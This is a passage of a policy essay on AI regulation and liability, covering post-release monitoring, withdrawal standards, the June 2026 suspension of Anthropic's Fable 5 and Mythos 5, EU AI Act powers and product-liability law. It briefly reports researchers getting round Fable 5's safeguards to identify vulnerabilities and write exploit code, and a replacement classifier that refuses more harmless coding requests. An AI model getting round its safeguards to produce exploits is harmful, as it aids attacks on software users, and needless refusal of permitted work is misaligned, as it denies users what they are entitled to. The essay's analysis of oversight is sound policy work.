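A developer's incentives also differ from a drug regulator's. OpenAI loses sales when it holds a model back, so its decision to do so is some evidence that it took the test results seriously. It may also have wanted to avoid another public failure after the Hugging Face breach. In May, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives. The same objection applies to OpenAI, which chose the bar, ran the tests and could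 have released the model if its executives had weighed the results differently.

The decision also covered only public release, and OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know much less about how developers decide whether internal use is safe.

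## Monitoring a released system and withdrawing it

A reviewer who approves a system has to predict how people will use it and how often it will hurt them. After release she can check those predictions, but she has less power over the developer. The AI Now Institute found that the FDA's ability to act and its record of success both drop significantly once a product is on the market. The reviewer should therefore decide before release which data the developer will collect and which results would make her intervene.

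### What to watch

Under a demonstrated-safety standard, the reviewer must check whether the evidence behind the approval still holds by watching for failures, untested uses, and changes in behaviour after updates. Under a population-risk standard, she must also find out who uses the system, what it replaced for them, and whether it harms people who don't use it.

| What to watch | Needed for | Who holds the data | Privacy cost |
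|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | Both standards | Developer's logs; hospitals and courts for the injuries | High, because someone has to read private conversations |
| New uses | Both standards | Developer, and companies that build products on the model | Moderate, if software sorts conversations by topic |
| Changes between versions | Both standards | Developer | Very low, because testers can rerun the same prompts |
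| Who uses the system | Population risk | Developer, in part | Moderate to high, if users must prove their age or report their health |
| What users gave up | Population risk | Usually nobody | Moderate, because it takes surveys about sensitive choices |
| Harm to non-users | Population risk | Police, hospitals, insurers, security firms | High, if investigators must link a victim's records to a user's conversations |

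Closer monitoring can also change who uses a system. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of customer data to find and study attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this had real costs with customers. A law firm that cannot let a supplier keep its prompts may choose a model with less monitoring, and a population test would have to count any harm that follows.

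The hardest information to get is what users would have done without the assistant. A developer could ask a random sample of them, but their answers would be guesses. If the developer released the assistant in some regions before others, the reviewer could compare total calls to nurse helplines in the two sets of regions, without anyone having to identify a caller.

### Why incident reports do not give a rate

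To compare how often two chatbots cause serious injuries, a reviewer needs to know how many users each has and what share of the injuries is reported, as well as the number of reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that she receives 60 reports for chatbot A, which has 30 million users, and 20 for chatbot B, which has 2 million. A has three times as many reports as B, but B has five times as many per user (10 per million, against 2 for A). If people report one in ten of A's injuries and half of B's, the true totals are 600 and 40, and both chatbots cause 20 serious injuries per million users.

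The first count didn't include the number of people exposed. The second didn't account for the share of injuries that people report, which can change quickly when a newspaper covers a case. Even the corrected rate doesn't show how many injuries the chatbots caused, because some of the injured people would have suffered the same harm anyway.

Drug regulators have the same difficulty with voluntary reports from doctors and patients, which are good at revealing rare and strange reactions but not an increase in something common. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the drug went on sale, because a randomized trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many patients who take painkillers are old enough to have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor who saw a heart attack had little reason to suspect the drug.

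American law already required companies to pass on reports of harm they received. In 2007 Congress gave FDA more power to demand studies after approval and told it to build a system that searches for harm without waiting for reports. The system, Sentinel, uses insurance claims and health records. These cover people who took a drug and were fine as well as people who were hurt, so FDA can calculate how often harm occurs and compare similar patients who took different drugs. The insurers keep the records on their own computers, run FDA's queries and return mostly totals.

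An AI developer could answer a reviewer's queries in the same way, but an insurer has records of both the prescription and the later hospital visit, while a developer has only the conversation. To find out about injuries, the reviewer would need volunteers who let her link their chatbot accounts to their medical records. If one assistant injured 50 users per million a year and another injured 100, she would have to follow about 470,000 users of each for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

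The European Commission lacks a complete count of incidents. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to it, but according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in November that the reports it was receiving gave no overall view. She had learned of some cases from the press, and said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) are doing. The Commission had therefore asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Their answers would give a count of incidents but not a rate. For agents, a useful rate would be incidents per task attempted or per hour run, rather than per customer, since a company can run thousands of agents without a single customer.

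### When to warn, restrict or withdraw

Drug law requires FDA to withdraw approval if new evidence shows that a drug is unsafe, or that the company's evidence no longer shows it to be safe. FDA must first produce the new evidence. If that evidence raises serious enough doubt, the company must prove that the drug is safe. Tobacco law requires FDA to withdraw a product if selling it is no longer appropriate for the protection of the public health. An unchanged product can start to fail this test if its buyers shift from smokers to teenagers.

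The table applies the two standards to AI.

| Response | Demonstrated safety | Population risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A failure or a use that the approval evidence did not cover | Signs that users are leaving something safer, or that non-users are being harmed |
| Restriction | Too many failures in one use or group, with the rest still acceptable | Total harm would fall if one use or group lost access |
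| Withdrawal | The developer can no longer show that any worthwhile use is safe | Total harm would fall if everybody lost access |

A population test for withdrawal needs a new estimate of what people would use instead. The previous section described a symptom checker that injures 50 people per million users each year. Two million of its users would otherwise have called a nurse helpline, where the rate is 10 per million, and one million would have done nothing, at 70 per million. Releasing it therefore added 60 injuries a year, and withdrawing it should prevent 60 a year if the helpline is still open. If the helpline closed when its callers left, all three million users would have nothing, and withdrawal would cause 60 more injuries a year. In that case, the reviewer should reopen the helpline before withdrawing the symptom checker.

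A system that once passed can also fail later if the baseline improves. The safer assistant from the opening example causes 600 injuries a year among its 12 million users. If rival assistants now cause 20 injuries per million users a year, and its users would switch to them, withdrawing it would reduce the total to 240.

The burden of proof is difficult to assign because neither side has all the evidence. If the reviewer must prove that withdrawing a system would reduce total harm, the developer has a reason to collect as little data as possible. But if the developer can be required at any time to prove the opposite, a useful system could be withdrawn because nobody ran the right survey. A workable rule would follow drug law, with the reviewer first producing evidence of a serious problem and the developer then having to answer it. If the developer has not collected the data it agreed to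 collect, the missing data should count against it. Both drug and tobacco law already let FDA withdraw a product whose maker repeatedly fails to keep required records.

### The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has forced a released frontier model offline, though it applied neither standard. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to selected organisations for cyber defence with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could have access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled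 both models for everyone.

Lutnick relied on two export-control powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other comes from the Commerce Department's regulations and covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers to restrict every foreign person.

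It is also doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory could copy much of a model's ability by training on the model's answers. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada challenged the order in court but dropped the case after access returned, so no judge ruled on the question.

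The letter contained no details of the danger. Anthropic said that officials gave it only verbal evidence of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

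Officials describe the decision differently. David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and issued the order "reluctantly" when it refused, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic works with White House after AI security scare*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks. He also said the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

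On 26 June Commerce let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three promises from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) criticises the letter for giving no criteria for reimposing them and no right to a hearing or appeal. The law firm had represented the customer that sued, but its description of the terms can be checked against the letter.

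A reviewer applying a demonstrated-safety standard would have asked whether the Amazon report undermined the case for release. Anthropic had said at launch that people would probably find narrow ways round the safeguards, but that thousands of hours of testing had found no method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. One narrow bypass was therefore only weak evidence against the safeguards, because it was likely even if they were as good as Anthropic claimed. According to Anthropic, government researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the model had met a high standard before it went offline.

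Under a population-risk standard, the reviewer would have asked what users turned to after the withdrawal. Many could have switched to models that, on Anthropic's evidence, could find the same flaws. The repair had the same weakness, because requests to Fable 5 that the new classifier blocks go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found those flaws. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that allied governments also lost access to Mythos, which they were using to look for weaknesses in critical systems. That loss could have left non-users less safe.

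These arguments rely heavily on Anthropic's own tests, and the government may have had evidence that it did not publish. But the government did not name a limit that the model had exceeded or a baseline risk that it had increased. The order also singled out foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the same bypass. That restriction makes much more sense as an attempt to keep a technology from foreign militaries than as a judgment about safety. Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by saying that the model's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already in use. As with other comparisons to competitors, that could be true even if the total risk was too high.

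### Who can check now

The European Commission has the broadest formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself and fine developers that refuse access. Earlier that year it depended on developers to volunteer access. The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* that OpenAI had offered to let the Commission examine a cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had made no such offer after four or five meetings about Mythos.

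When the European Commission evaluates a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for the model's weights, its source code and the systems that host it, and for as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators tried, which makes it harder to prepare a model for the test. It can also appoint outside experts after checking their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

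In late August the Commission sent its first binding requests for information, which covered outside evaluation and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It is also building its own test facilities so that it does not have to rely on developers' claims, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, but the Commission has confirmed only the requests.

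These powers go well beyond checking a developer's claims, but they suit a safety review better than a population test. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can request information it needs to assess whether a developer complies with the Act. Developers must assess systemic risks, so the Commission can ask how they track misuse. It would find it harder to justify asking how many users had stopped seeing a therapist, unless it could tie the answer to a systemic risk. Evaluating the model wouldn't show how many had, either.

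The rules for withdrawal are looser than those for gathering evidence. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request safeguards when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It requires only that restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model be "necessary and appropriate". In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act.

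American states will mostly check whether developers follow their own documents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and will require large developers to report safety incidents, which will provide more incident counts for calculating rates of harm. Illinois adds independent audits from 2028. California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, which could help officials identify them but would not gather evidence about the systems. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. If an auditor compares a developer only with its own safety plan, and the plan leaves out harm to non-users, the developer can pass without measuring that harm.

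Federal testing under the June executive order is narrower still, since it measures what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified benchmark and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that outsiders cannot catch mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors.

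The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to embed in their companies could come closest to gathering population evidence. They could see how many people use a system, how use changes after an update, and how many hours its agents run, which would supply the denominators the Commission lacks. They could also persuade the company to survey its users or to release a safeguard to a random half of them first. But they would be there by the company's consent, and they still could not see hospital and police records. A reviewer could require, as a condition of approval, that the evaluators have access and the right to report to her directly, so that a company could not end the arrangement when the results became embarrassing.

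## How the choice of standard affects liability

Suppose a woman who has never used an AI assistant asks the new one from the opening example how to replace a light switch. The assistant gives her wrong instructions, and she gets an electric shock that injures her badly. A reviewer had approved the assistant because it would cut serious injuries from 1,000 a year to 600, and that estimate was correct. The woman sues the developer.

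The developer can't defeat her claim by pointing to the lower total, because the people who escaped injury are other people and a court cannot offset her hospital bills against their benefit. A carmaker whose new model halves the death rate is still responsible for a fuel tank that explodes in a minor collision. Nor can this developer argue that she would have been hurt anyway, because she is one of the two million newcomers who had not previously suffered this kind of harm. Even if she had switched from the older assistant and halved her risk, the wrong answer would still have caused her injury.

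### What a court compares

In an American product-liability case, an injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A product can be defective because of its design or inadequate warnings. Courts judge designs in two main ways. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's risks against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer design the maker could have used. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, made that comparison central to its 1998 restatement of product liability.

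Suppose that a filter on questions about wiring and medicines would have prevented 150 of the 600 injuries, including hers. It would also have blocked some useful answers, and 40 other people would have been injured without them, for a total of 490 injuries. The court compares the 600 injuries with this total, whereas the reviewer compared them with 1,000.

Evidence about the whole population does matter in this second comparison. Under the Institute's rule, it isn't enough that another design would have saved the person suing if it would have created other dangers just as great. If the filter had led to 200 other injuries instead of 40, the developer would have a good defence. The data a developer collects for a population-risk review could therefore help either side in court.

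A reviewer applying a drug-style standard also weighs risks against benefits, so her review overlaps more with the court's. But she can approve a product whose benefits outweigh its risks even if the developer could have made it safer at little cost.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

These tests apply only to products, and American courts have traditionally not counted ideas and information as products. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The court held that the contents of a book are not a product, though it suggested that software that doesn't work as designed might be one. A chatbot's wrong answer about a light switch resembles both the contents of a book and software that doesn't work as designed.

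In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida issued the best-known ruling on chatbots. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The judge also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeal court tested the judge's reasoning.

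The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. They claimed that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI had failed to warn of its dangers. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that Adam had misused the product. Even if evidence showed that ChatGPT lowers the national suicide rate, it would not settle such a case, because the family could still argue that OpenAI had a safer way to handle a conversation with a suicidal teenager.

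The Florida judge's distinction is easier to apply to some injuries than to others. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. In the light-switch case, the harm came from the content of the answer, so the developer would argue that it resembles the mushroom case. The woman would reply that the missing filter was a design choice.

California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. It doesn't make a developer liable for everything its system does, because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that the injured person was partly at fault. DLA Piper (2025) notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret the ban.

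### Medical devices, drugs and tobacco

Even a strong claim can fail if federal law preempts, or displaces, the state law behind it. A clause Congress passed in 1976 bars states from imposing any safety requirement on medical devices that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court has applied that clause differently depending on what the FDA decided about the device.

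Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed in 1990, which led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). Her doctor blamed a defect in the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead as "substantially equivalent" to devices on sale before 1976, but had told Medtronic not to treat this as an endorsement of its safety. An equivalence review took the FDA an average of 20 hours, and a full approval took 1,200.

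The U.S. Supreme Court allowed Lohr's claims about the lead's design because the equivalence review assessed whether a new device matched an older one, not whether it was safe. A new device could pass by matching an old one that was dangerous. Bexis (2017), on a blog about defending drug and device makers, doubts that this description still fits the review and points out that the Court took it from an article favourable to plaintiffs.

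Twelve years later, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), which involved a device with full approval. A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery. His doctor had inflated it beyond the limit on its label, which also warned against using it in patients with Riegel's condition. FDA had found a reasonable assurance that the catheter was safe and effective, and Medtronic needed permission to make changes that affected its safety. By eight votes to one, the Court held that the approval imposed federal requirements specific to that device, and that a jury could not add to them by finding the design or label inadequate. People can still sue if a manufacturer breaks FDA's rules.

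Justice Antonin Scalia argued that regulators can ask how many more lives a riskier but more effective device would save, while a jury sees only the person the device hurt, because "the patients who reaped those benefits are not represented in court". His reasoning supports judging products by their total effect. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, quoted a former FDA chief counsel who described approval and lawsuits as separate layers of protection, since even a thorough review can miss a danger. She also found it hard to believe that Congress had silently taken away the right to sue from people injured by defective devices.

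Drug approval also involves rigorous review but mostly doesn't block lawsuits, so the rigour of the review does not decide these cases. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Diana Levine had lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinician injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug in a risky way. A Vermont jury found that Wyeth should have given a stronger warning, but Wyeth argued that FDA had approved the label. The Supreme Court ruled for Levine by six votes to three because FDA's rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, and there was no clear evidence that FDA would have rejected the change. Congress had also never written a preemption clause for prescription drugs. In 2011 the Court blocked similar suits against makers of generic drugs, who have to copy the brand-name label and so could not have changed the warning.

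In the 2009 Act, Congress stopped states from setting their own standards for tobacco products but left liability under state product-liability law unchanged. A user can therefore sue if an authorized e-cigarette explodes in their pocket. The Act also forbids makers to tell customers that FDA has approved a tobacco product. That fits a population-risk standard, because FDA's finding that a product benefits the population is no assurance to any particular buyer.

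### What follows for AI approvals

A finding that a model is no more dangerous than its competitors should not block lawsuits, by analogy with Lohr's case, because the competitors may be dangerous too. A finding that one particular version is acceptably safe, with a ban on changing it without permission, would be more like the approval in Riegel's case. A finding that a release lowers total harm falls between the two, because it is specific to the product and takes account of harm but doesn't establish that the product is safe enough for its users.

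The analogy is limited because all these cases depended on what Congress had written. Congress could give a developer immunity after a weak review, or allow every lawsuit after a strict one. The Tobacco Control Act's clause protects lawsuits regardless of how a court views the population-risk standard. Without a preemption clause, a developer would usually have to show that it could not obey both federal and state law, or that the lawsuit would obstruct Congress's purpose. The voluntary federal review of AI models would be a poor basis for either argument.

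Liability also depends on how freely a developer can update its system. A developer that can add a warning or a filter without waiting for a new review is in Wyeth's position and will struggle to claim that its approval prevented the change. If every update needs a new review, the developer is closer to Medtronic's position. A strict rule on updates could therefore protect the developer from lawsuits as well as users from untested changes.

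A federal law that overrides conflicting state "requirements" on AI could also block lawsuits by injured people, even if it never mentions lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that when Congress refers to a state's "requirements", the term normally includes the duties that courts enforce through lawsuits. Members of Congress might vote for such a law and not realize until years later that it had this effect.

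### Liability in the 2026 proposals

In its June framework, Anthropic says that complying with a federal scheme should not by itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbour (protection from liability for those who follow set rules) or a presumption against liability. It says federal law should preempt state law only for specific functions, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, and that courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. It also says federal law should not displace common-law claims, which include most injury suits, outside those functions.

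Anthropic's later draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts. That list doesn't include lawsuits, but a bill that follows the June framework should explicitly preserve them.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is less definite. It says liability rules should "preserve accountability for severe harms" and not provide "blanket safe harbors", which leaves room for narrower ones. OpenAI also wants Congress to preempt state laws that regulate the same frontier safety risks, but doesn't say whether preemption would extend to injury suits.

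In a critique that shares the title of OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that OpenAI takes a position on liability without defining a standard. Courts usually base liability on conduct, such as carelessness, but OpenAI bases it on the severity of the harm, which could leave people with significant but lesser injuries without a remedy. Congress would still have to decide what care a developer owes, who can sue, and whether compliance is a complete defence or only evidence of care. These gaps matter more because the federal evaluators in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, so lawsuits would be one of the few consequences for a developer that ignored their advice.

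The Senate draft would create a duty of care and override state AI laws, according to Stan. If the final text lets injured people sue for a breach of the federal duty, they might lose little. If only the government can enforce the duty, and the override extends to state injury law, they could lose their state claims without gaining a federal one. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act will face the same choice when they turn their outline into a bill. A duty to publish a safety framework can exist alongside lawsuits or replace them, so the text should make clear which is intended.

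### What happened to California's SB 813

California came close to protecting certified developers from liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the original bill, which would have had the state attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence against any claim except intentional misconduct. The organisation sponsoring the bill, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

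The committee gave the example of a company that puts certified software into its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. A company would have a reason not to look for dangers in a certified system, so that nobody could later accuse it of causing harm on purpose.

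In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. An injured person could have overcome this presumption with evidence. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version, which included neither the defence nor the presumption.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), treats a developer's audit to a recognised standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Audits are voluntary, and the state does not endorse the audited systems. The audits cover the controls a developer needs to comply with state law, so a good result may show that a company was well run but not that its assistant gave safe advice about wiring.

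The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued against the original bill that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. The final law still allows this, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer. The committee thought the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough incentive. That will be hard to judge for some time, because the state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for auditors.

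### The EU's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue over harm from AI systems. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person will not have to argue that a chatbot counts as one. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

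The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. The injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Proving these would be difficult with a large language model, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Someone with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.

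A court must presume that a product was defective in any of three situations:

- The developer fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the injured person shows that they are likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

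Breaking a safety rule hurts the developer more than following one helps it. A court must consider safety rules when deciding how much safety people were entitled to expect, but a product can meet them all and still be defective. Compliance is a complete defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. American courts take a similar view when no federal law preempts the claim.

The presumption that applies when a developer breaks a rule may do little for people injured by ordinary mistakes. The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models concern systemic risks, and a developer could argue that these duties were not meant to prevent one bad answer about a light switch. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, so departing from it would not in itself trigger the presumption.

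The directive has no defence based on lower total harm. However, a product is not defective under it merely because a better one exists or comes out later, so a developer won't lose a case simply by improving its next model. If a developer had surveyed its users or counted its model's wrong answers as a condition of approval, an injured person might obtain the results through disclosure and use them in court. This possibility gives developers another reason to collect as little data as the conditions of approval allow.

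### Whether approval should protect a developer

The best argument for protection is that lawsuits can keep a useful product off the market, because the developer pays the people its system injures but gets nothing from the people it saves. To see when this matters in the light-switch example, suppose that each injury costs $500,000, the filter costs $20 million a year, and the developer would earn $200 million before paying for either. The older assistant is an open-weight model that stays in use whatever happens.

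| Liability rule | Cost without the filter | Cost with the filter | Developer's best choice | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval blocks all suits | $0 | $20 million | Release without the filter | 600 |
| Developer pays for injuries that a safer design would have prevented | $75 million | $20 million | Release with the filter | 490 |
| Developer pays for every injury | $300 million | $265 million | No release | 1,000 |

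The middle rule gives the best result, and the risk-utility test is meant to work roughly that way. Scalia worried that juries who see only the victim will tend towards the last rule. But many injured people never sue, because they can't afford to or don't realise that a chatbot's advice was wrong, and this moves the result towards the first. It is not obvious which error is larger for AI, and the few chatbot cases so far are too recent to show it.

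Protection from lawsuits does more damage under a population-risk standard than under a strict safety standard. The reviewer in the example would approve the assistant with the filter (490 injuries) or without it (600), because both figures are below 1,000. If approval blocked lawsuits, the developer would have no legal reason to install the filter, and could let injuries rise to 999 without the assistant failing the test. A reviewer with a limit of 500 injuries would have required the filter, so blocking lawsuits would do less damage.

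American vaccine law is a compromise that compensates injured people while largely protecting manufacturers from lawsuits. After lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the market in the 1980s, Congress set up a fund in 1986 that compensates people for vaccine injuries without proof of fault, paid for by a small tax on each dose. A similar fund could suit AI systems that help most users and badly hurt a few. But officials have a list of injuries that particular vaccines are known to cause, whereas the harm from a chatbot is much more varied and harder to trace. A charge that rose with each developer's injury rate would also give developers a reason to install safeguards such as filters, which a flat tax would not.

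None of these rules works well for catastrophes. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most 5 percent of the harm, so the threat of lawsuits gives it far too little reason to be careful. For these risks, lawsuits can supplement a review before release but can't replace it.

For ordinary injuries, protection from liability is easiest to justify when the reviewer has examined the same danger in the same version of the system, considered safer designs, and received all the relevant evidence from the developer. Even then, a presumption that an injured person can rebut would be safer than immunity, because the reviewer may have missed something. If the reviewer had studied the filter and found that it would cause more injuries than it prevented, the developer would have a strong defense against the claim by the woman with the light switch. If the reviewer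 had only compared 600 injuries with 1,000, no one outside the company might have asked about the filter before the lawsuit.
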